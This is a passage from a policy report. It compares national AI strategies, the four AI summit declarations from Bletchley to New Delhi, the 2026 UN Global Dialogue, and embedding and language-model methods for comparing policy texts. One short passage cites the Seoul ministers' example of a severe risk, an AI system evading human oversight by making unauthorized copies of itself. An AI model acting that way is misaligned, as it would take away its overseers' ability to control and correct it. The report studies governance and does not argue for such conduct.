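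The strategies' shared omission of national security may not mean that governments agree about it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments may deal with it in separate documents, such as Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy, which refers to AI throughout. The same may be true of regulation, since a member of the European Union has less reason to promise a national AI law when the Union has already passed one. A zero shows that an item is missing from one document, but the government may still have a policy on it elsewhere. The stricter column is therefore safer to quote for rare items, as long as readers take it as a measure of what strategies contain rather than what governments do.

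### Research as a goal, an approach and a principle

The most widely shared item is an approach, and two of the goals are among the rarest items, so agreement does not always weaken from goals to means. This is possible because Faveri and Bhasin scored goals and approaches independently, so a strategy can receive a 1 for an approach and a 0 for every goal that the approach might serve. In the environmental study, by contrast, two countries could match on an instrument only if both had a policy.

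The result also depends on what they count as an approach. As evidence that Spain's 2024 strategy supports research, they quote passages on collaboration between public bodies and companies, new university degrees and training grants. These are different instruments, and a strategy that proposed a national laboratory or a tax credit instead could also be coded 1. Two strategies can therefore match on "support national AI research" without sharing a single instrument. In this report's terms, the code is closer to an intermediate goal, that the country should do more AI research. It is a real finding that 71 strategies share this goal, but not a very surprising one.

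The codebook comes closest to measuring instruments where it separates legislation and regulation from softer means such as standards and certification. Fewer than 30 strategies focus on legislation and regulation, so at most 15 per cent of pairs share that focus. If research support is counted as a goal and legislation represents the instruments, the familiar pattern of more agreement on goals than on instruments partly returns. Human rights still does not fit, since it is a goal and appears in only 23 strategies. An item's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a goal or an instrument. Governments widely share the aim of a stronger AI economy and the broad means to it, but they less often include rights as an aim or legislation as a means.

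Part of that contrast comes from comparing broad codes with narrow ones. The four highest counts all belong to broad codes. "Ethical AI use", for example, has ten specific codes beneath it, from privacy to explainability, so a strategy can qualify in many ways. Human rights is a specific code, which Faveri and Bhasin placed, rather oddly, under the goal of becoming an AI leader, so it is fairer to compare it with other specific goals. Research and development appears in 56 strategies as a way to build capacity, and skills and innovation in 49 each. Human rights is still less than half as common as any of these, so the breadth of the codes does not fully explain the economic slant.

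Faveri and Bhasin judged that 23 strategies treat upholding human rights as a goal, but the number that mention rights at all may be much higher. The codebook also lists upholding human rights as a specific principle under ethical use. A government that wants growth and promises to respect rights while pursuing it could therefore receive a 1 for the principle and a 0 for the goal.

Research appears in all three parts of the codebook: among the goals as a way to build capacity, among the approaches as the leading one, and among the principles as "fund research". International cooperation also appears in all three. One sentence about funding a university could therefore be coded 1 in three places, and averaging the whole codebook into a single similarity score would count agreement on research several times. Classifying each item by the purpose stated in its own document would remove most of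 the repetition. If a strategy promises to make the country competitive through research, competitiveness is the goal and research is a means.

### Similar from the start, or growing more similar?

Faveri and Bhasin say that convergence accelerated after 2020. To trace change, they grouped the strategies by year of publication and counted how many included each item. These totals depend heavily on how many strategies were published each year.

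| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies in the sample | 3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

The count for an item that every strategy contained would rise from 3 to 18 in the first two years and then fall to 5 by 2022, even though agreement on it was complete throughout. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem but decided against percentages because a year with three strategies can easily produce 0 or 100 per cent. Grouping the years into longer periods would have helped, since 35 of the strategies date from 2017 to 2020 and 39 from 2021 to 2025.

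Only three strategies lack research support, so the share that include it can't have changed much between the two periods. If all three came from the earlier period, the share rose from 91 to 100 per cent, and if all three came from the later one, it fell from 100 to 92. Governments that published strategies therefore agreed on research almost from the beginning and had little room to converge. Larger changes were possible for items that were neither rare nor nearly universal. Faveri and Bhasin report notable increases after 2020 in mentions of explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a result) and reliability. Because the two periods contain similar numbers of strategies, a large increase in these mentions would be hard to attribute to the number of strategies alone.

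Even percentages would not establish convergence, because different countries publish strategies each year. The 2017 strategies came from Canada, China and Finland, while the 2024 strategies include those of Bangladesh, Jamaica, Nigeria and Zambia. In this dataset, the only governments that can be compared over time are those with both an original and an updated strategy.

It is unclear how many governments have two versions of their strategy in the sample. An appendix lists 83 countries with an accessible strategy and marks 20 of those strategies as written in another language. That leaves 63 countries for 74 documents, which suggests about 11 updates. But the text says 11 non-English strategies were excluded, which would mean more countries and fewer updates. Comparing each update with its predecessor would involve few cases, but it would show what governments changed when they revised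 their plans. The pooled figures, however, count a government with two versions twice.

### Three regional strategies of very different lengths

Faveri and Bhasin also examined how closely national strategies match their region's strategy, which they call vertical convergence. They found the closest match in Africa, where national strategies shared the African Union's emphasis on growth, benefits to society, ethical use and data protection. Only two of the national goals there were missing from the regional text. European Union members matched the European Commission on leadership, skills and regulation, but most gave less attention to diversity and inclusion than the Commission did. The Nordic-Baltic match was mixed. The national strategies shared five goals and ten approaches with the regional text, but also contained many items that it lacked.

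The three regional texts, however, are hardly comparable. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has about 60 pages and fifteen objectives, which range from start-ups and datasets to human rights and Africa's part in global AI governance. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) has about 25 pages and concentrates on computing power, data, industrial use, skills and easier compliance with the EU's AI law. The Nordic-Baltic strategy is presumably the Nordic Council of Ministers' *AI in the Nordic-Baltic region*, a declaration of about one page that digital ministers signed in Stockholm in May 2018.

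A longer text has room for more codes, so fewer national items will be missing from it. Faveri and Bhasin's ranking of the three regions, with Africa first and the Nordic-Baltic countries last, matches the order of the documents from longest to shortest. Three cases cannot prove that length explains the ranking, but it is a simpler explanation than the ones they offer. They conclude that the Nordic-Baltic strategy works more as a statement of values than as a plan for governing AI, but a one-page declaration has little room for a plan. Taking only the items in the regional text and measuring what share of them each national strategy contains would have reduced the problem.

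Faveri and Bhasin write that Ireland's 2024 strategy mirrors the Commission's ambition for global leadership, but the Commission's plan dates from April 2025, so it did not shape the Irish text. Ireland may have followed earlier European documents, such as the 2018 Coordinated Plan on AI, or the Commission may have taken up aims that member states already had.

For Africa, they suggest that governments with little capacity to write AI policy used the African Union's continental strategy as a blueprint. This is plausible for Kenya and Egypt, whose 2025 strategies came after it, and the African Union did urge its members to write national strategies. But experts from member states helped draft the continental strategy, so national ideas may also have shaped it. Only drafting histories or interviews could show how much influence ran in each direction.

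### What a one or a zero leaves out

Coding the strategies as ones and zeros takes judgement. The codes describe underlying themes that strategies may express in different words, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a passage on "responsible growth" states a goal or a principle. Researchers usually guard against this by having two people code the same documents separately and publishing how often they agree, but Faveri and Bhasin give no such figure. Another researcher could use their spreadsheet of supporting passages to check the ones, but would have to read the strategies again to check the zeros. Jobin and colleagues did more to limit subjective judgement. One researcher tagged the relevant text in their 84 documents, and two then sorted the tags into categories and checked them for consistency.

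Counting each item separately also doesn't show whether the parts of a strategy fit together. Azin and Zandhessami (2025) examined this in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, using strategies from a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that the more coherent strategies tied economic goals firmly to funding for innovation, while a common weakness was that ethical goals lacked matching regulation. This is consistent with Faveri and Bhasin's low count for legislation but adds only modest support, because the sample was small and its size is given only as "15-20" strategies.

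The restriction to English probably does little damage to the main results. Even if Faveri and Bhasin left out all 20 strategies marked as non-English, support for research would remain far more common than a human-rights goal. If none of the 20 supported research, the share that does would fall from 96 to 76 per cent, and if all of them had a human-rights goal, its share would rise from 31 to 46 per cent. The restriction matters more for claims about regions, since the missing texts include those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. It may also bias the sample towards shared themes, because a government that publishes its strategy in a foreign language is partly writing for readers abroad.

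A code of 1 does not show how much weight a strategy gives an item. A strategy with one line on ethics scores the same as a strategy with a chapter on it, which makes it hard to support Faveri and Bhasin's warning about "ethics washing", the use of ethical language without commitments behind it. Faveri and Bhasin do show that many strategies endorse ethical use without mentioning dignity or inclusion, each of which appears in fewer than 35 strategies. But judging whether a government means what it writes about ethics requires looking at budgets, laws and enforcement, which they did not code. A code also may not show whether a strategy is for or against something. The Nordic and Baltic ministers mention regulation to promise that they will avoid it where it is unnecessary, and a researcher who coded only whether a text discusses regulation would group them with a government planning a strict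 new law.

The dataset does not record settings. Canada launched a new strategy in June 2026, too late to be included. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the strategy aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034 and to create 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years. Canada would receive a 1 under a code for adoption or competitiveness, as would a government that aimed for 20 per cent by 2040 or gave no figure.

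## Four AI summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments write their national strategies separately, so a researcher can measure how similar the documents are. A summit declaration, a non-binding text that governments endorse at an international meeting, needs a different approach because all its signatories accept the same words. Declarations can differ in which governments endorse them, what they aim to achieve and how demanding they are.

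Governments have held four such summits on AI. Countries at the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, agreed the text in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the texts from the second, held in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders there endorsed a short declaration with an annexed statement of intent on safety science, and ministers endorsed a longer statement the next day. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the statement from the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration from the fourth, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft of the New Delhi text from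 nine days before the final version, which made only small corrections to spelling and grammar.

### Who endorsed which text

| | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries endorsing | 28 | 10 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| Of the 28 Bletchley countries | 28 | 10 | 25 | 22 | 26 |
| Pairs of those 28 in which both endorsed | 100% | 12% | 79% | 61% | 86% |
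| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | Not invited | No | Yes | Yes |

The European Union endorsed all five texts, but the table counts only countries. The Bletchley figure leaves out New Zealand, which joined in October 2024.

Convergence has to be measured over a fixed set of countries. The total in the top row has more than tripled since 2023, but most of the 90 countries were not at Bletchley. Among the 28 that were, endorsement fell until Paris and then partly recovered. Of the six that did not endorse the Paris text, five endorsed the New Delhi one (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and Türkiye again did not. Nigeria endorsed the Paris text but not the New Delhi one.

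A government can also endorse a declaration without changing any policy. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a news agency report, counted 88 countries and organisations endorsing the New Delhi text on 21 February and 91 three days later. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, and the ministry's list has 92. The declaration's wording is the same throughout. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Colombia joined after the summit, and nothing in the declaration required them to do anything differently.

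Only 18 countries endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts and the ministers' statement from Seoul: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The number falls to eight if the Seoul leaders' declaration is used instead of the ministers' statement. Within either group, every pair of countries matches at every summit, so this measure cannot show convergence among them. Neither group includes the United States or China, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

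A country can be missing from a list of signatories for several reasons. China could not have endorsed the leaders' declaration at Seoul because the hosts had invited it only to the ministerial session, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. China attended that session, and the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes it as engaging in the safety discussions but does not list it as a signatory. The Independent also reported at the time that China took part in the talks and did not sign. We can therefore infer more from China's absence from the ministers' statement than from its absence from the leaders' declaration, though we can't infer from either which passage, if any, it objected to.

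The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the Paris text, for almost opposite reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the British government "agreed with much of" the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. Five months later, a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation in a letter to another member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

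If joint absence counts as similarity, Britain and the United States match perfectly on Paris, as do 14 other pairs from the Bletchley group, and the figure for Paris rises from 61 to 65 per cent. The effect is small, but the stricter rule is safer because governments can decline to sign for different reasons. Britain thought the text was too vague about global governance, while the United States seems to have thought it contained too much global governance.

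### A coding method for non-binding texts

Lists of names leave out what the governments put their names to. A reader can compare the texts themselves in five steps:

1. Split each text into statements with one main verb and one object. A sentence in which governments "recognise" four things becomes four statements.
2. Mark each statement as a goal, an instrument or a setting, judging by the purposes stated in the same text.
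3. Record the verb and who is supposed to act.
4. Rate the statement for obligation, precision and delegation.
5. Have a second person repeat the work separately, and publish how often the two agree.

The ratings in the fourth step come from *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), in which Abbott, Keohane and colleagues describe how law-like an international agreement is. Obligation is how far the parties are bound. Precision is how clearly the text defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give a third party to interpret the rules, apply them or make new ones. All three are matters of degree and can vary separately, so an agreement may be legally binding but too vague to enforce. A four-point version for summit texts might look like this:

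| Score | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Governments recognise, welcome or take note | No identifiable action or product | No outside body has a role |
| 1 | They state an aim or a plan | An identifiable action or product | An outside body advises or reports |
| 2 | They resolve or commit, without legal force | An action with a date, amount or test | An outside body monitors them |
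| 3 | They accept a legal duty | A rule with little room for interpretation | An outside body makes binding decisions |

No summit declaration can score 3 for obligation, because none is legally binding. The next table applies the method to one statement from each declaration. To keep the rows comparable, each statement concerns how governments would build shared knowledge about AI systems or their risks.

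| Text | Statement, in brief | Layer | Verb | Who acts | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Instrument | Resolve | Governments | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul, leaders | Promote cooperation on safety research through networks of safety institutes | Instrument | Strive | Governments | 1 | 1 | 0 |
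| Seoul, ministers | Identify thresholds at which risks would be severe, with proposals before the Paris summit | Setting, not yet fixed | Plan | Governments, with companies and researchers | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris | Start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel | Instrument | Reaffirm commitment | Participants, through the UN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi | Develop the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices | Instrument | Recognise | Not stated | 0 | 1 | 0 |

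Obligation is lowest at New Delhi, but it does not decline steadily from Bletchley. The Paris row scores as high as Bletchley's on obligation and higher on delegation, because a scientific panel would advise governments from outside. But the Paris participants were only reaffirming a commitment they had made in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, so a coder measuring what each summit added could reasonably score the row lower.

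A single row of the table can't represent a whole declaration. In their sentence on safety, the Paris signatories commend the first two summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, which scores 0 for obligation. Choosing that sentence for the table would suggest that obligation collapsed a year earlier than it did. Comparing whole texts therefore requires coding every statement and publishing the distribution of scores as well as the average.

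Verbs are also a poor guide on their own, because the firmest verbs in the New Delhi and Seoul texts go with the vaguest promises. The word "commit" does not appear in the Bletchley text, where the governments mostly "affirm" and "resolve". At the end of the New Delhi declaration, the signatories "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". That scores 2 for obligation but 0 for precision, since no one could say what a government would have to do to break the promise. The ministers at Seoul likewise say they are "committed" to supporting advances in AI technology, but they only "plan" to work on thresholds.

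The New Delhi text names nine instruments, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a network of scientific institutions and two playbooks. A researcher who coded only whether a text mentions an instrument would rank it well above Bletchley. But the signatories only "recognise" two of the nine and "take note" of the other seven, and in United Nations usage taking note of something expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

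Settings are almost entirely missing. None of the texts contains a capability threshold, a compute limit or a minimum standard for testing. The ministers at Seoul came closest, with the plan in the third row of the table. They described AI capabilities that might count as a severe risk, such as giving meaningful help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, or an AI system evading human oversight by making unauthorized copies of itself. But they left the thresholds to be worked out with companies and researchers, and the Paris statement doesn't mention the plan.

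Coders need to work from the adopted text, not the announcement of it. The UK Government's press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement itself, ministers plan to collaborate on identifying thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals". The Independent went further than the press release and reported that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. A coder using the news report would have scored the commitment too high because the report presented a plan as a promise.

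### Whether the goals themselves moved

A word search confirms the published claim that the New Delhi text never uses "risk" or "safety". "Safe" is missing too.

| Uses in the main text | Bletchley | Seoul, leaders | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "Safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| "Human rights" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The Bletchley declaration is the longest of the four texts, which explains some of the difference but not a fall from 18 to zero. The decline is also less smooth than it appears in the table. The ministers' statement at Seoul uses "risk" more than 20 times, so if the table used that text for Seoul, it would show concern about risk rising for six months and then dropping sharply. Some of the later uses of "safety" are only parts of names, such as the title of the Bletchley summit in the Paris statement.

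Governments may pursue the same goal under another name, so counting words cannot settle whether they have dropped it. The New Delhi text has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories describe "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as the foundation of public trust. A coder should probably mark this as a safety goal of some kind, although it covers much less than the Bletchley text. At Bletchley, governments wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems in keeping AI under control and aligned with human intentions, and nothing in the New Delhi text corresponds to either.

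The stated priorities changed in the same direction. At Bletchley, the agenda for cooperation on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) had two items: understanding the risks and building policies to address them. At Seoul, leaders made safety one of three "interrelated goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. The Paris statement has six priorities, one of which includes "safe" among its adjectives. The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars. One concerns trustworthiness, and the others cover skills, social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources and economic growth.

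Access was already an aim at Bletchley, where governments wrote about bridging the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity. Similar language appears in every later text. The amount of text devoted to access changed, but a coder who recorded only whether the aim appeared would miss this.

The 18 countries that stayed throughout endorsed both the warning about catastrophic harm and the declaration that leaves it out, so they remained identical on this measure while the content of their agreement changed. The declarations are good evidence that the goals governments were willing to announce together changed, but only weak evidence that their own goals did. Each summit had a different host with its own theme, and a government may sign a declaration about access while still worrying about loss of control, because endorsing a new text does not withdraw support for the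 earlier one.

### The United States at New Delhi

The American position is the best test of what an endorsement means, because the same administration refused the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi one a year later. Its view of international rules had not softened. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the White House science adviser and head of the US delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that AI governance must be local, and warned against joining international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

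Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the endorsement noteworthy given the refusal at Paris and the administration's wider retreat from multilateral bodies. Coding the two texts makes it less surprising, because a government that rejects global governance gives up nothing by endorsing the New Delhi text. The Paris participants had reaffirmed a commitment to new UN bodies on AI governance, whereas the New Delhi signatories promised to respect national sovereignty, recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and repeatedly described initiatives as voluntary.

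The text therefore probably changed to suit the United States, rather than the United States changing its position to suit the text. The European Union, which already had a binding AI law, endorsed the same declaration, as did China. Governments with such different instruments could all sign because the wording did not require them to choose a particular one. Kratsios's own view is unclear. He welcomed the change of theme from safety to action to impact, but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic". He also complained that forums such as the UN dialogue on AI maintain an atmosphere of fear.

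In the same speech, Kratsios called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks necessary to earn the public's trust, and favoured rules for particular sectors and uses. His objection was to who makes the rules, a disagreement about delegation that a comparison of goals alone would miss.

### What the early declarations led to

Defenders of summit declarations can accept most of this and still find the texts useful. They argue that a declaration is meant to start cooperation, and that a vague text that brings rivals together may achieve more than a precise one that half of them refuse. On this view, the scores for obligation matter less than what officials do afterwards. This standard is fair, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts meet it reasonably well.

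The United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In their statement of intent at Seoul, leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network to advance the science of AI safety. The US Commerce Secretary then set out plans for a first meeting in San Francisco, and South Korea pledged to found its own institute, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

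The network began in November 2024, six months after Seoul. The AI Security Institute (2026), as Britain's institute is now called, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya had endorsed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Neither China nor India is a member. The text with the fewest signatories thus led to the clearest joint institution, which is some evidence that a small group with a specific plan achieves more than a large one with general aims. Perhaps, though, these governments were already keen to work together and would have done so without a declaration.

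Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes also led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The network has since published a document on best practice, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes its purpose as building shared ways to understand advanced systems. This effort to make the members' tests comparable comes closer to convergence on an instrument than anything in the declarations. It does not extend to settings, because governments whose institutes run the same test can still disagree about what score is too dangerous.

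In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the removal of "safety". The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as coordinator.

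The new name fits the drift in the declarations, but a change in vocabulary does not necessarily mean a change in practice. Testing continued, and the United States stayed in the network. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Three months earlier, the United States had endorsed a declaration without the word "safety" in it, so the instrument remained in use after the language of the goal had changed.

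The other main product of the early summits is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. After Bletchley, a British minister announced it to Parliament as a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared at the start of the Seoul summit, where ministers resolved to support further editions. The report gives governments a shared account of the risks but does not recommend policies.

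The report may have had some effect. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July 2026 whose participants thought views of AI risk were converging across international forums. They gave part of the credit to this report and to a newer one from the UN's scientific panel. Both cover threats to jobs, biological security and individual autonomy, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. But Bengio led the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two reports are not independent. The participants were also giving their impressions, which are much weaker evidence than a comparison of government policies before and after the reports.

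The defence works best for cooperation on evidence, where governments built institutes, a network and a shared scientific review that provide information without binding anyone. The defence works badly for the thresholds planned at Seoul, the one item that would have needed governments to agree on a setting. In the environmental study, too, contact between governments helped with policy presence but not with settings.

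It is harder to judge how much credit the declarations deserve. Britain launched its institute shortly before Bletchley, so the declaration cannot have caused it, though the prospect of hosting a summit may have. The Seoul statement of intent is more likely to have had an effect, because it described the network before the network existed. Records of when officials first proposed each body would help separate the effect of a text from the effect of the meeting where governments endorsed it.

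### The UN dialogue and its rivals in 2026

The Paris commitment to a UN dialogue and scientific panel also led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations, far more than had endorsed any of the summit texts. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but 193 is the number entitled to attend. The United States, whose science adviser had criticised the forum in February, sent a more junior White House official to speak.

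The UN dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary rather than a declaration. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reported "four areas of emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI holds great promise if its opportunities are weighed against its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit; human rights, especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that the full summary stresses the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it.

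"Risk" and human rights reappear in this text. But a summary by two chairs carries even less obligation than a declaration, because it records what they heard and no government has to endorse it. The word "convergence" is also imprecise here, because this was the dialogue's first meeting and the chairs had no earlier one to compare it with.

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares the statements that governments made in Geneva and concludes that a human rights-based approach to AI divides them. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The article also concludes that universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

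The evidence for the division is weaker than it appears. Japan endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, all of which refer to human rights, and China endorsed two of them. A speaker with a few minutes may leave out a goal that the government still holds, so the silence could reflect a difference in priority rather than a disagreement. But this also weakens the co-chairs' case, since agreeing that rights "must be considered" falls well short of agreeing that they should be the basis of AI policy.

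The finding about access has better support. Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultations before the dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. This suggests that the emphasis at New Delhi was more than an Indian preference. It does not show that governments had changed their priorities since 2023, because the Bletchley summit involved 28 countries and many of the rest, whom nobody had asked, may have cared more about access all along.

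Meanwhile, the two largest AI powers were building separate groups. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington on a pro-growth approach to AI, alongside an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Because it founds an organisation, this agreement would probably score higher for obligation and delegation than any of the four summit declarations. Both governments had endorsed wider access to AI in New Delhi in February 2026, but the American-led group would spread AI through trade with American partners, and the Chinese-led group through a new international body with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai.

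## Comparing AI safety documents with language models

A careful reader needs hours to code a summit declaration by hand, and the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of texts, from 45 pairs for ten documents to nearly half a million for a thousand. Researchers have therefore started to use software, which can apply the same categories to every text, including new ones as they appear. They mostly count words, compare numerical representations of sentences, or ask a language model for a score.

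### Similar wording, different commitments

Consider two invented rules for AI companies:

- Developers must halt training if tests reveal dangerous capabilities.
- Developers may consider halting training if tests reveal dangerous capabilities.

A company that carried on training would break the "must" rule, but nothing it did could break the "may" rule.

To compare them by word count, a program turns each sentence into a vector, which here is a list of how often each word occurs. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a and b:

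cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

When no word repeats within a sentence, this equals the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths. The rules have nine and ten words and share eight (treating "halt" and "halting" as one word), so they score 8 / √90 = 0.84 out of 1. The sentence "Companies are required to stop training when evaluations uncover hazardous abilities" means much the same as the "must" rule but shares only the word "training" with it, so the pair scores 0.10.

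Researchers usually refine the count with a weighting called TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. It works well for identifying a document's topic. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 91 mostly American policies and found that "export" and "control" were typical of national security texts, and "risk" and "incident" of safety texts. TF-IDF is poor at identifying what a document requires, because "must", "shall" and "may" occur in nearly every law and so get almost no weight.

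Sentence embeddings solve the paraphrase problem. A neural network trained on large amounts of text converts each sentence into a long vector, placing sentences with related meanings close together, and the cosine formula compares these vectors instead of word counts. "Halt" and "stop" end up near each other because people use them in similar contexts, but so can opposites, for the same reason. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence stating that funding "may be available" scored 0.98 against the same sentence with "not" added, but 0.96 against an affirmative version with two words changed. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a similar test, in which a headline should score much higher with a paraphrase than with its negation.

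Further training helps embedding models recognise negation, but perhaps not obligation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) found that a strong embedding model rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). Retraining the model on negated and hedged sentences changed these scores to 0.39 and 0.85. However, it also trained the model to treat a hedged sentence as similar to the original, as with "I will probably go to school" and "I will go to school". That is sensible for most purposes, but a researcher comparing duties with options needs a model that distinguishes such sentences.

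Carvão and colleagues cut 91 policies into 1,854 overlapping passages, compared each passage with 31 descriptions of policy content, and kept each document's best match for each description. They warn that their scores measure whether a topic is present and do not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. A bill exempting small companies from safety tests could therefore score as high on testing as a bill imposing them.

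Most of the scores also fell between 40 and 65 out of 100. The 20 documents chosen as model safety policies averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues take this as evidence that the two subjects really overlap, which is plausible for cybersecurity. But they acknowledge that embedding models tend to squeeze scores into a narrow range.

Similarity scores also depend on which passages are compared. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (Albayrakoglu and Aydin, 2026) uses eight embedding models to compare the EU's AI Act with descriptions of three ethical theories. The Act's preamble was closer to every theory than its legal provisions were. If the same holds for comparisons between laws, two acts could score as similar because of the aims in their preambles, even if their provisions have little in common. The eight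 models' scores were also on such different scales that Albayrakoglu and Aydin combined the models' rankings instead, so a score of 0.8 means little without the name of the model.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute's crosswalk

A language model can explain how "must halt" differs from "may consider halting", so asking one for a score ought to work better. Three researchers at the Japan AI Safety Institute tried this on AI safety documents. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, built an automated crosswalk, a comparison of two documents item by item under one shared list of categories. They used the 15 categories of the institute's Activity Map on AI Safety, which draws on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the Seoul Declaration. The procedure, run in Japanese throughout, had three steps:

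1. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities described in each document, with supporting quotations, and assigned each activity to a single category.
2. For each pair of documents and each category, five other models summarised both documents' activities and described how they differed.
3. Each model gave a similarity score from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). If either document had no activity in a category, the score was 0.

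Semitsu and colleagues compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other documents. The ten were very different in kind and included South Korea's framework act on AI, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, an OECD report on AI in government, a French strategic review and two White House texts. Five language models scored each of the nine pairs in 15 categories, which produced 675 scores.

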